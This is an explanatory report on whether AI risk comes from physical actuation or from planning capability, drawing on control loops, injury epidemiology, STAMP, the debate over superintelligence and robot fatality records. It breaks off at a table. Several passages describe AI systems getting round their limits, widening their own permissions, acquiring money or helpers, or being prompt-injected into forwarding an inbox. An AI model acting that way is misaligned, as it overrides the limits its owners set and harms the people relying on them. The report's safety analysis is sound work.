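# Physical actuation and intelligent control as separate sources of AI risk

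## What the distinction between actuation and planning means

Physical actuation turns commands into effects, such as turning a motor, opening a valve or applying a brake. Intelligent control chooses the commands. An artificial intelligence (AI) system needs some of both to change anything outside itself, and either can be the reason it does harm. A heavy robot arm that swings at the wrong moment can break a bone even if the program controlling it is trivial. A system that plans well may do serious damage through something as ordinary as an email account.

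For decades, few products combined a strong machine with flexible planning. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how older robots ran fixed code inside metal cages, and safety standards were based on the assumption that an engineer who could map a robot arm's path could bound its risk. Newer robots for homes and hospitals use foundation models, the internet-trained models that also power chatbots, to interpret requests and plan actions in unfamiliar rooms. These robots are embodied AI, which senses and acts on the physical world through a machine. Software agents, AI models that act through digital tools and accounts, have no body but may have access to a company's records or machinery.

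### One loop in a robot arm and in a database

Automated machines work in a loop. According to *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the loop consists of sensors that measure the process, a controller that interprets the measurements in light of a target, actuators such as valves, breakers, switches and motors, and the signals that pass between them. When something disturbs the process, the sensors register the change and the loop runs again.

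A warehouse robot arm, for example, moves parcels from a conveyor belt into bins. A camera locates the parcel, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position (sense). The controller chooses a grip and a path to the right bin (plan), then sends each motor a target speed (command). The motors turn (actuate) and the parcel rises (effect). The joint sensors then measure the arm's new position, and the controller corrects for any error.

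When a robot arm hits a worker, the force of the blow depends on the arm's mass and speed, not on why the controller sent the command. At a given speed, the blow is the same whether the command came from a misread camera image or a deliberate plan. But whether the arm moves at all while someone is in its path depends a good deal on sensing and planning. In Barez's example of a kettle, the tilt, flow and trajectory are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The motor limits how much harm is possible, and within that limit, much depends on whether the controller has interpreted its surroundings correctly.

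A software agent runs the same loop. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. Suppose a retailer asks such an agent to clear duplicate entries from its customer database. The agent reads the request and the results of a query (sense), works out which entries belong to the same person (plan) and writes a database instruction to delete the duplicates (command). The database server carries out the instruction (actuate), and the duplicates are gone (effect). The agent's next query returns the updated records, and the loop repeats.

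The credential the agent logs in with takes the place of the motor here. The server does the work, but the credential determines which instructions the server will accept. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guidance entry from a software-security organisation, gives the example of a tool meant only to read data that connects under an identity that can also update, insert and delete it. If the model mistakes ten thousand valid customer records for duplicates and tries to delete them, the server will return an error under a read-only identity but delete the records under one with delete rights, even though the model has made the same mistake.

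A credential does differ from a motor in how easily its power can be increased. Giving an arm more force requires building a bigger arm, but an administrator can expand a login's permissions in a minute, and so can an agent that has the right to manage logins.

### The terms

Eight terms cover both loops.

| Term | Meaning | Warehouse arm | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator | A device that turns a command into a physical effect | Joint motors and gripper | None of its own; the credential fills the place |
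| Access | The accounts, permissions, tools and network connections through which a system can change things | The connection to the warehouse's order system | The login and the rights that go with it |
| Authority | Everything a controller can bring about through the actuators and access it has | Any movement within reach, up to the motors' top speed | Any change the login allows |
| Controller | Whatever issues the commands: a person, a fixed program or an AI model | The computer that plans the movements | The AI model |
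| Planning capability | How well a controller finds and carries out sequences of actions that reach a goal, including in situations nobody foresaw | Finding a way round a fallen parcel | Matching two entries for one customer despite a misspelling |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | A person within reach while the motors have power | Deletion rights over the only copy of the records |
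| Severity | How bad the harm would be if the accident happened | From a bruise to a fractured skull | From an hour's repair to the loss of every record |
| Guard | A device or program, separate from the controller, that blocks or limits dangerous commands or effects | A fence whose gate cuts the power when it opens | A rule in the server that refuses bulk deletions |

Other authors use some of these words differently, and "capability" is the most likely to confuse. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use it for what an AI system can do under ideal conditions, which is a property of the system itself. They distinguish it from "affordances" (the opportunities a system has to affect the world) and "permissions" (what its developers authorise it to do with those opportunities). *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for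 governing AI agents, uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, for the actions an agent can carry out with its tools and resources, such as running code or changing documents. Two people can therefore agree that risk grows with capability when one means the model's own abilities and the other means its access to tools and resources.

"Authority" here consists mostly of affordances and permissions, and Stix and colleagues show why an agent needs both. An agent that can open and read a social media site but lacks permission to post can't publish anything, and neither can one that has permission but can't reach the site. Requiring a person to approve each action also narrows authority, because the controller can no longer bring about the effect alone.

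Planning capability has several components. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) describes long-term planning as reasoning about how to approach a problem, building a plan and executing it in steps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats the complexity of the goals an agent can handle and its generality, the range of roles and tasks in which it works, as separate dimensions. A chess program plans deeply but has almost no generality. Generality matters at least as much as depth for safety, because accidents tend to happen in situations the designers did not account for.

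This report uses "hazard" and "severity" in much the same way as the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard's worst severity category includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. It calculates monetary loss mainly from repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines, so a deleted customer database does not fit neatly. This report includes such losses in severity. The standard defines risk as a combination of severity and probability, and its matrix gives the same rating, "Medium", to an improbable catastrophic accident and a frequent negligible one. This report uses "guard" more broadly than the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which uses the word only for a physical barrier and calls anything else that reduces the risk, such as a light curtain that stops the machine, a "protective device".

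For simple machines, authority roughly determines how severe harm is and planning how likely it is. A stronger motor, for example, makes a blow worse without making it more likely. This division does not hold for a capable planner. OWASP describes an assistant that needs to read a mailbox to summarise it, but whose plug-in can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Reading and sending are each routine, and the harm comes from doing one after the other.

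### Four combinations

A thermostat combines weak planning with narrow authority. It compares one temperature with one target and switches the heating on or off. If it fails, the result is usually a cold house or a large bill.

An industrial press can crush a hand, although it plans no better than a thermostat. It has very few commands, so its authority is wide only in the sense that matters for safety, because the worst result those commands can produce is severe. Counting the commands available to a controller would rank a toy robot with twenty joints above the press, even though the press is more dangerous.

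A chatbot with no tools has the reverse pattern. It may be able to plan a chemical process in detail, but it can only output text. NIST leaves chatbots out of its request for this sort of reason and asks instead about agents that affect "external state", which it explains as persistent changes outside the agent system. The exclusion suits a document about agent security, but as a general account of danger it understates the risk from chatbots, because some readers act on the text. A chatbot's authority stays narrow only as long as its readers use their own judgement.

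An AI agent that runs an industrial plant plans well and has wide authority. It reads the instruments, sets valves, reschedules production and orders supplies, and it can respond to a breakdown that no programmer foresaw. It is hard to say whether such an agent has a body, and the answer matters little. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) proposed physical interaction, through sensors and effectors, as one possible ground for regulating a system, on the view that only embodied systems can *directly* cause physical harm. That view depends heavily on the word "directly", because a software agent with a login to the pump controls also moves water. NIST's questions about agents therefore include how they interact with machinery and internet-connected devices.

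### Changing one factor at a time

Separating the risk of actuation from the risk of planning requires changing one, holding the other fixed and comparing the harm. Comparing the thermostat with the plant agent shows very little about where danger comes from, because they differ in both. The plant's owner can test the effect of planning by keeping the valves and limits as they are and replacing a fixed program with an AI planner. To test the effect of actuation, the owner can keep the AI planner and change what it may do, from advising a human operator to moving the valves itself.

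Write H(c, a) for the expected yearly loss with controller c and authority a, and take some invented figures. Under the fixed program the plant loses 1 unit a year with narrow limits on the valves and 4 with wide limits. Under the AI planner it loses 1 with narrow limits and 12 with wide ones. Going from the fixed program with narrow limits to the AI planner with wide limits adds 11. If the owner widens the limits first, authority seems to account for 3 of the 11 and planning for 8. If the owner changes the controller first, planning seems to account for nothing and authority for all 11. The difference comes from the interaction term:

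H(AI, wide) − H(AI, narrow) − H(fixed, wide) + H(fixed, narrow) = 12 − 1 − 4 + 1 = 8

Those 8 units come from the combination, and no amount of data will divide them between its parts. There may therefore be no single answer to how much of the risk is due to intelligence. But an owner or regulator has to decide how much the loss would fall if this planner had narrower limits, and that question does have an answer (here, 11). Better planning also does not always add to the loss. If the AI planner notices a build-up of pressure that the fixed program misses, the loss might be 2 instead of 12.

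Holding one factor fixed while varying the other is difficult because each can affect the other. Stix and colleagues note that access to cloud accounts and credentials can let an agent raise its own privileges, and they expect that future systems may manipulate users into granting more. In such cases, changing the model also changes its authority. A wider set of tools also improves planning, because a model that can run code or consult other AI systems can solve problems it could not solve alone. An experimenter can partly address this by enforcing the limits outside the model, in a server or switch that the model cannot alter. Outside the laboratory, owners tend to give the most access to the models that plan best, because those models make the most profitable use of it. A simple count of accidents would then show harm rising with both access and planning ability, without showing which was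 responsible.

### Where the money and the rules go

An owner with a fixed safety budget can spend it on the machine, its permissions or the model, and legislators have much the same choice about what to regulate. The EU has recently shifted some of its rules towards the machine. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, a law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add these requirements, and EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what it writes. The change was a late amendment and had long been contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the German occupational-safety body KAN. The Machinery Regulation already limits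 a machine's authority without reference to its intelligence. It requires that a machine whose behaviour evolves by itself not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".

Stix and colleagues would begin with deployment and permissions, because a company can withdraw an unnecessary permission today, while researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. They concede that tight limits make a system less useful and that a future system might get round them. NIST sought evidence on controls that include work on the model itself, such as training it to resist instructions hidden in the material it reads, as well as restrictions on tools and human approval of consequential actions. Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right". Whether the danger lies in a system's power or its intelligence is disputed, and the main disagreement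 is over how far such layers can be trusted against a very good planner.

The available evidence does not vary actuation and planning equally well. Injury records compare machines of different force and reach, but most of those machines have simple controllers. Accident investigations sometimes cover a machine whose software or authority changed while everything else stayed the same, but such cases are few. Statistics on driverless cars come close to comparing different controllers in the same vehicle, but the roads and weather seldom match. Experimenters can put different models in one robot, or give one software agent different permissions, but they have to stage the harm. Incidents with software agents involve real losses, but the model, permissions and task usually differ between incidents.

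## Arguments about whether danger lies in power or in intelligence

Injury researchers, safety engineers and AI theorists locate the source of danger at different points in the control loop. The earliest of their theories places it at the end of the loop, where a force acts on a body.

### Harm as energy that reaches a body

In the 1940s a few epidemiologists began to study injuries the way they studied infections. *From monocausality to systems thinking*, a paper on the causes of sports injuries, recounts that one of them, John Gordon, compared a typhoid outbreak among circus performers with a nightclub fire and found that the deaths followed a similar pattern. The comparison lacked an equivalent of the germ. Gordon suggested objects such as a loose board or a glass-panelled door, but Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, objected that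 injuries happen without either.

Haddon, a physician who worked on road safety, credits the psychologist James Gibson with arguing in 1961 that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, and that the energy must be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached nearly the same view independently three months later. He also addressed cases that fit less neatly, such as water and cyanide, which injure by interfering with the body's own energy exchange, and frostbite, which comes from a lack of heat.

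Injury depends on how fast energy is transferred to or from the body, as well as on how much. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) cites John Stapp, who, properly strapped in, went from 632 miles an hour to zero in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average deceleration of about 20 times gravity. For a robot arm, the energy of a blow is roughly half the moving mass times the square of the speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. For example, a moving mass of ten kilograms carries 20 joules at 2 metres a second and 5 joules at 1 metre a second.

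Haddon turned the idea into ten strategies for reducing harm, which range from never creating the hazard to rehabilitating the injured. Applied to a warehouse arm, they suggest a lighter arm, a lower top speed, brakes, a fence, padding and a release for a trapped hand. Most of these work even if nobody knows why the arm moved. Baker and Haddon similarly argue that airbags and well-designed guardrails save lives whether a crash begins with a drunk, inexperienced or suicidal driver or with a burst tyre or ice. Attempts to improve drivers' behaviour were much less effective. One professionally made television campaign, which would have cost about seven million dollars to run nationally, did not increase the use of safety belts. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, also say that most of Haddon's strategies protect people who do nothing to protect themselves.

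The best argument for putting safeguards at the actuator is that a limit on force applies whatever the fault in the controller, including faults that nobody has thought of. The comparison with drivers makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is, since engineers can retrain or replace an AI model far more easily than a population of motorists.

A larger gap in the theory is that a controller often releases energy that its own actuator does not supply. A small motor that opens a sluice gate supplies little energy itself, and the water does the damage. Haddon's third strategy, preventing the release of a hazard that already exists, covers such cases, but it places the safeguard at the reservoir rather than at the motor. Deleting a customer database involves no injurious energy at all. By 1980 Haddon had extended the ten strategies to every environmental hazard, including governments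 that wage war, and this wider version relied little on the physics of energy. He also wrote that the analysis centres on ways to reduce harm rather than on causation. It can therefore support a limit on a robot arm's speed without showing that the arm, rather than its controller, was the source of the danger.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In STAMP, an accident happens when the control loop fails to enforce a safety constraint, such as "the arm must not move while a person is within reach". The loop can fail in four ways. The controller may not send a command needed for safety, such as a stop. It may send a command that is unsafe in the circumstances. It may send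 the right command too early, too late or out of order. It may also hold a command for too long or drop it too soon. Many of these errors happen because the controller's model of the process doesn't match the real state of the process.

One of Leveson's examples is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, their sensors produced a brief signal like that of a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still some 40 metres up. No part broke, engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software followed its written requirements. Baker and Haddon had described a similar problem in road crashes thirty years earlier. When a driver pulls out in front of a car hidden by a building near the junction, people blame the driver, although the building and the narrow view from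 most cars contributed to the crash.

STAMP provides the best argument that danger lies in neither power nor intelligence alone. Shutting off a lander's engines is correct on the ground but fatal in the air, so neither the engines nor the shutdown command is dangerous by itself. The danger depends on whether the controller has enough information about the situation to use its available commands safely. A robot in a nursery can therefore be unsafe even if it has much more information than a press that senses almost nothing but is safe behind a fence.

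A critic can object that almost any accident fits STAMP's description once it has happened, so no accident could count against the theory. STAMP also does not estimate how severe an accident will be, whereas the amount of energy involved is a reasonably good guide to the severity of blows and burns. Both objections matter less for STAMP's usual purpose, which is to find missing constraints before an accident. The theory is also compatible with Haddon's remedies, because limiting a motor's speed is one way to enforce a constraint. An engineer who attributes danger to the whole control loop still has to decide where in the loop to intervene.

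### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, made an early argument that the danger lies in intelligence. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) recalled the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines would come to dominate mankind. Wiener wrote that the machines of Butler's day were far less hazardous because they "involved only power, not a certain degree of thinking and communication".

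Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a learning machine can find strategies its designer did not foresee and act on them faster than anyone can understand them. A person with a working off switch may therefore not know in time that it is needed.

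Wiener also raised the problem of purpose. He compared automatic machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants a wish exactly as the wisher worded it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock. He also imagined a machine that learns to wage nuclear war from a war game, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

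Modern language models rarely take instructions as literally as the monkey's paw does, so some of Wiener's examples don't apply to them. His war game example still does, because a machine trained on a score can learn to pursue the score even if it understands ordinary speech.

Wiener's examples also give power a larger role than his remark about Butler suggests. The checkers program outplayed its maker but was harmless because it could only move pieces on a board. He feared the same kind of learning in a machine that controlled missiles. His most quoted warning, that people must be sure of the purpose they give a machine, also applies to machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere. If a machine acts slowly and reversibly, people have time to correct a mistaken purpose.

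### Whether capability leads to power

The current dispute is about AI systems that might come to plan much better than people in almost every field, which many writers call superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reduce the fear of such systems to two claims, that rising capability gives AI systems more power and that more power leads to a loss of human control. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", which is close to authority. They treat capability as a property of the system itself, so the first claim is roughly that more planning capability leads to more authority.

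Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. They propose preventing capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. In their account, people who fear superintelligence consider this hopeless and instead try to make powerful systems safe through alignment, the attempt to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

The best argument from those who think the danger lies in power is historical. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they have gained knowledge, tools and technology that let them alter the planet's climate. If power comes more from what a mind can use than from the mind itself, controlling what an AI system can use should control its power.

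Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. A phishing attack may involve collecting public profiles, choosing a target and writing a persuasive email, and no single step is malicious. Only the attacker's software contains the whole plan, so a spam filter or a browser warning offers better protection than a model trained to refuse. They also expect organisations to give AI systems authority slowly. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to run. Their analysis excludes military AI, which is a large exception.

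The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that a sufficiently intelligent system will gain power beyond the limits its owner sets. Their argument does not require the system to have malice or a body. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently good planner will tend to find it useful to acquire them. A system that can send messages can earn or steal money online, pay people to do physical work, persuade someone who has a password, or break into other computers.

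*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, responds to their historical argument by asking how people developed technology if not through intelligence. It answers the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest by arguing that powerful people hire clever ones, and that an AI system could hire both people and other AI systems. In response to the claim that people will extend authority to AI slowly, it notes that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that many people let AI answer messages they haven't read.

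Narayanan and Kapoor answer the point about history by arguing that, although intelligence may have produced technology, much of the knowledge behind it came from trying things out in the world. They add that experiments on people or institutions take time, however clever the experimenter is. Self-driving cars, they note, needed more than two decades of gradually harder trials because each round had to be safe enough to run on real roads.

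Much then depends on whether a planner can get power through other people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The reply cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, tailoring its arguments to its opponent, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But the loser of a debate gives up nothing by conceding. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such low stakes in earlier tests, where a subject might give up a £20 bonus to charity. The reply also cites suicides linked to chatbot conversations. These are much more serious evidence, but they concern people in distress rather than officials guarding a control room.

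Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction proved correct, an AI could still act through people, because someone who accepts a fair wage to collect a parcel or install a server is acting in their own interest. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, describes a different obstacle, which is that AI would now have to cause physical harm mostly through humans, and the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. This obstacle is real, but capable robots would weaken it. An AI might also avoid it by dividing the work so that no helper sees the whole plan. The hired people would then lack context, just as the model does in Narayanan and Kapoor's own phishing example.

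The evidence is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of capability itself. They expected AI to far outperform people on few real-world cognitive tasks, mostly those where speed was decisive. The reply gives two counterexamples in which speed was not the main obstacle. People had reached about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI has found new proofs for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years. However, neither result gives an AI system any authority, so progress in mathematics does not settle whether the first link holds. The historical argument establishes that an AI system needs tools and access to do much harm, and the argument from useful resources explains why a good planner would have reason to seek them. How often such a planner would succeed against well-maintained controls is a factual question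 that neither argument can answer.

### Safe movements and sound decisions

Robot engineers face a narrower version of the dispute, because they have to decide which failures a safety system should catch. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates action safety from decision safety. Action safety means keeping the robot's movements within physical limits, for example by avoiding collisions and excessive force. Decision safety means choosing an action that suits the situation, for example not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. A third category, human-centred safety, covers whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time.

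Kim and colleagues describe action safety as "largely addressed" by control theory. A typical safety filter uses a mathematical model of the robot to predict where a command would take it, and changes the command if the robot would enter a forbidden region. The filter doesn't need information about the robot's goal. It also cannot distinguish a setting where handing someone a knife is dangerous from one where it is helpful, because the movement may stay within every limit on speed and force in both.

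Some researchers on physical AI conclude that the field has put its safeguards at the wrong layer, and that almost none cover the AI model's decisions. Their argument has some merit, because a filter that prevents a robot from bumping into a child will not stop it from setting a pan of hot oil within the child's reach. Gibson's theory is still useful here because it identifies the oil's heat as what would burn the child, but limiting the force of the robot's arm would not protect the child from that heat.

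Both halves of the conclusion go too far. Kim and colleagues list several kinds of check on decisions, including language models that judge a proposed plan, learned models that predict its consequences and methods that estimate the robot's uncertainty. These checks perform much worse in unfamiliar conditions, and attackers can fool the language models. The filters used for action safety depend on a forbidden region defined in advance and an accurate model of how the robot moves. Kim and colleagues write that both assumptions often fail in unstructured places such as homes. The rare physical failures that matter most are also the hardest to learn from data. "Largely addressed" is a fair description of action safety for an arm in a surveyed factory cell, but less fair for a household robot.

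Barez's claim that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time needs a similar qualification. A cage holds a bolted-down arm whatever plan the arm's controller invents. A home robot, however, has to share the room with the people the cage used to protect. The new planner makes sharing the room useful, so the owner removes the barrier.

### Why percentage shares mislead

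A percentage, such as "60% of the risk comes from the system's power", is a poor way to settle these disputes. In the earlier example of the industrial plant, the share depended on which factor the owner changed first. Shares can also lead to a bad decision, as in a second invented example where the planner is either sound or faulty. The table gives the expected harm per year in arbitrary units.

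| | Narrow authority | Wide authority |
|---|---|---|
| Sound planner | 1 | 10 |
| Faulty planner | 2 | 100 |

The company starts with a faulty planner, wide authority and 100 units of harm. Narrowing only the authority reduces the harm to 2 units, or by 98%. Fixing only the planner reduces it to 10 units, or by 90%. Both percentages are correct, but they add up to 188% because both include the harm that occurs only when the planner is faulty and the authority is wide.

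There is a standard way to force the shares to add up. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members, by averaging what each member adds over every order in which they could join. Here the amount to divide is 99, the difference between the worst case and the best. Starting from the best case, there are two orders:

- Authority first: widening it adds 9 (from 1 to 10), and the faulty planner then adds 90 (from 10 to 100).
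- Planner first: the fault adds 1 (from 1 to 2), and widening the authority then adds 98 (from 2 to 100).

The average for authority is (9 + 98) / 2 = 53.5, and the average for the planner is (90 + 1) / 2 = 45.5. These add up to 99, but 89 of those units are the interaction term (100 − 10 − 2 + 1), which the method splits equally between the two. An equal split is a reasonable way to divide a bill but a poor guide to action, because a manager who reads that authority accounts for 54% of the excess may expect narrower limits to remove about half of it, when they would remove nearly all of it.

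The manager needs to know the reduction from each measure and its cost. Suppose that narrowing the authority forgoes useful work worth 20 units a year and fixing the planner costs 5. Narrowing the authority then gains 98 − 20 = 78 and fixing the planner gains 90 − 5 = 85, so fixing the planner is better, even though authority has the larger share. Doing both gains 99 − 25 = 74, which is less than either measure alone. If narrowing the authority cost less than 13 units, it would be the better choice, though the shares would be the same.

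Baker and Haddon reached the same conclusion without a calculation, writing that the choice of countermeasures "should not be determined by the relative importance of contributing factors". Although between half and three quarters of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently started had been drinking, Baker and Haddon prioritized the measures that would reduce injuries most, such as better guardrails.

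### When the two can be separated

The table depends heavily on the assumption that "narrow authority" stays narrow whichever planner is in place. If a faulty planner can widen its own authority, the company may think it is in the cell with 2 units of harm when it is moving toward the cell with 100.

Suppose that the faulty planner gets round its limits in a fraction *p* of years, and that the harm in such a year is the full 100. The expected harm under narrow limits is then

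2 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p* = 2 + 98*p*

If *p* is 0.1, the result is 11.8, which is worse than the 10 that remains after fixing the planner and leaving its authority wide. The two measures are equal when *p* is about 0.08, so, costs aside, narrow limits are the better single measure only if the planner gets round them less than about once in twelve years. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect that good engineering can keep *p* low as planners improve. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect *p* to approach 1 for a planner much more capable than the people who set the limits.

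Actuation and planning can be treated as separate sources of risk only if the planner cannot enlarge its own authority. An industrial press meets this condition because no program can give it a stronger motor. A robot whose speed limit is a setting in its own software may not meet it. Software agents have already gained access that nobody gave them, and Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, warn that systems with access to their own hardware may remove guardrails.

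Car drivers are an older example of capable planners who can reach the safeguards meant to control them. Baker and Haddon report that when manufacturers fitted 1972 cars with a buzzer and a light to remind people about safety belts, most people got around the devices and belt use did not rise substantially. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had operated their belts in a set sequence. Belt use rose to about half of drivers, compared with a quarter in cars without this feature, but almost half still did not wear belts.

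Starting with a short list of permissions is not enough to meet the condition if the system can add to the list. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* gives least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires, as Principle 1 for managing AI agents. The condition also has to hold for the planner currently in use, and limits that contained last year's model may not contain its replacement. An owner can test the limits by putting a stronger model behind them in an isolated copy of the system, giving it a task that wider access would make easier, and then checking whether the list of things it can change has grown.

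## What injury and fatality records show about robots

Most industrial robots run fixed programs that cannot expand their own authority, so records of the deaths and injuries these robots have caused show what harm strong actuators can do with almost no planning.

### Forty-one deaths in the United States

The main US count of robot-related deaths at work is Layne (2023), *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal record that aims to include every death from a traumatic injury at work. Officials compile it from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files, and usually need two documents to confirm that a death was work-related. Each entry includes codes for details such as age and industry,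 and a short description of what happened.

The census had no code specific to robots, so Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless", "laser guided" and "cobot" (a robot built to work beside people), then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne counted a death if a robot arm knocked someone into a second machine, or if someone fell from a height while maintaining a robot, but not if the word "robot" appeared only in an account of the victim's usual duties. In a second reading, Layne coded the type of robot, whether it was stationary or mobile, whether it touched the victim while moving under its own power, and whether anyone was maintaining it.

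The search found 41 deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 34 (83%), and in 32 (78%) the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Running machinery caught or crushed 25 of the victims. Maintenance appears in 24 of the descriptions. Of the 17 that specify the maintenance task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

A fixed program often cannot handle jams and dirty sensors, so a person has to enter the robot's work area. In that sense, a lack of planning ability contributed to some of these deaths, because a robot that could clear its own jams would have given people less reason to come within its reach.

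Layne treats the figures for maintenance and robot type as lower bounds, because they include only the cases where someone wrote those details down. The share of deaths with maintenance mentioned in the record rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017, but the space for descriptions also grew, so the rise may reflect fuller reporting. Layne also thinks the search missed some deaths because it left out terms such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot".

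### Early deaths in the United States and Japan

Layne dates the first US robot death to 1979, when a parts-retrieval arm at a car plant struck a worker and kept running for half an hour before anyone found the victim. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin give a much fuller account of a July 1984 death in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986). They call it the first publicly documented US case.

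The robot in the 1984 case took castings out of a die-cast machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a press, in a fixed cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate surrounded it, except for gaps of 32 and 19 inches at the ends. An operator with 15 years' experience went inside while the robot was running, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The rear of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its program was still driving it along its path, and he died five days later.

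Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan and found five common features. The victims were experienced and trained, they went in to fix something they thought was wrong, and they bypassed a safety measure, knowingly or not. The robot then struck them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. One of the Japanese victims had climbed a safety fence, and another had restarted the robot before moving clear. Five published cases are too few to establish what is typical, but Layne's much larger set also includes many people who were working on a robot that could still move.

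Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the main factor in the 1984 death may have been the operator's behaviour. He had finished the manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier, and coworkers had warned him not to go inside the robot's work area. The researchers still recommended changes to the equipment, including fencing that completely encloses the robot, an end to the use of safety poles, and possibly software that reverses the arm when it meets an obstruction. The fencing would limit what the robot can reach, and the software would improve its controller. Since either might have saved him, it is hard to attribute the death to the machine or to its program.

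In these cases, the rails and fences contained the robots under their controllers' direction but did not stop the workers, who planned far better than the robots did. The workers meant no harm and found ways around the barriers because they wanted to finish a job.

### Injuries that people survived

Deaths are rare, so researchers have also used injury records. In the United States, employers under federal jurisdiction file a Severe Injury Report with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when a worker is hospitalized or loses a body part or an eye in an accident at work. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Employers filed 9,034 reports of all kinds in 2024, or about 25 a day, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). At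 that rate, eight years of robot accidents equal about three days of reports. OSHA estimates that federal rules cover only about half of US workers, and researchers can easily miss a robot accident if the report doesn't mention a robot.

In the 54 accidents with stationary robots, most of the 66 injuries were amputated fingers or broken bones in the head and torso. The 23 accidents with mobile robots led to 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs and feet. This pattern fits the energy theory of injury, since the body part injured tends to depend on the type of machine. A stationary robot's arm often works at the height of a person's hands and head, while a mobile robot moves along the floor.

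Sanders and colleagues studied causes by coding each written account for the task under way, the mechanism that set off the accident and the factors that contributed to it. They started with preset categories and added others that emerged from the text. They concluded that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, because a system that recognises only a whole person can miss fingers reaching into a gripper. They also recommended measures to limit the damage after contact, especially to fingers. The accounts often lacked the detail needed for a finer analysis, and the researchers asked for more structured and detailed ones.

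*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of records and also covers minor injuries. Three reviewers read 2,399 insurance claims with relevant keywords and kept the 1,076 that involved a robot.

| Source | Record | Total | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
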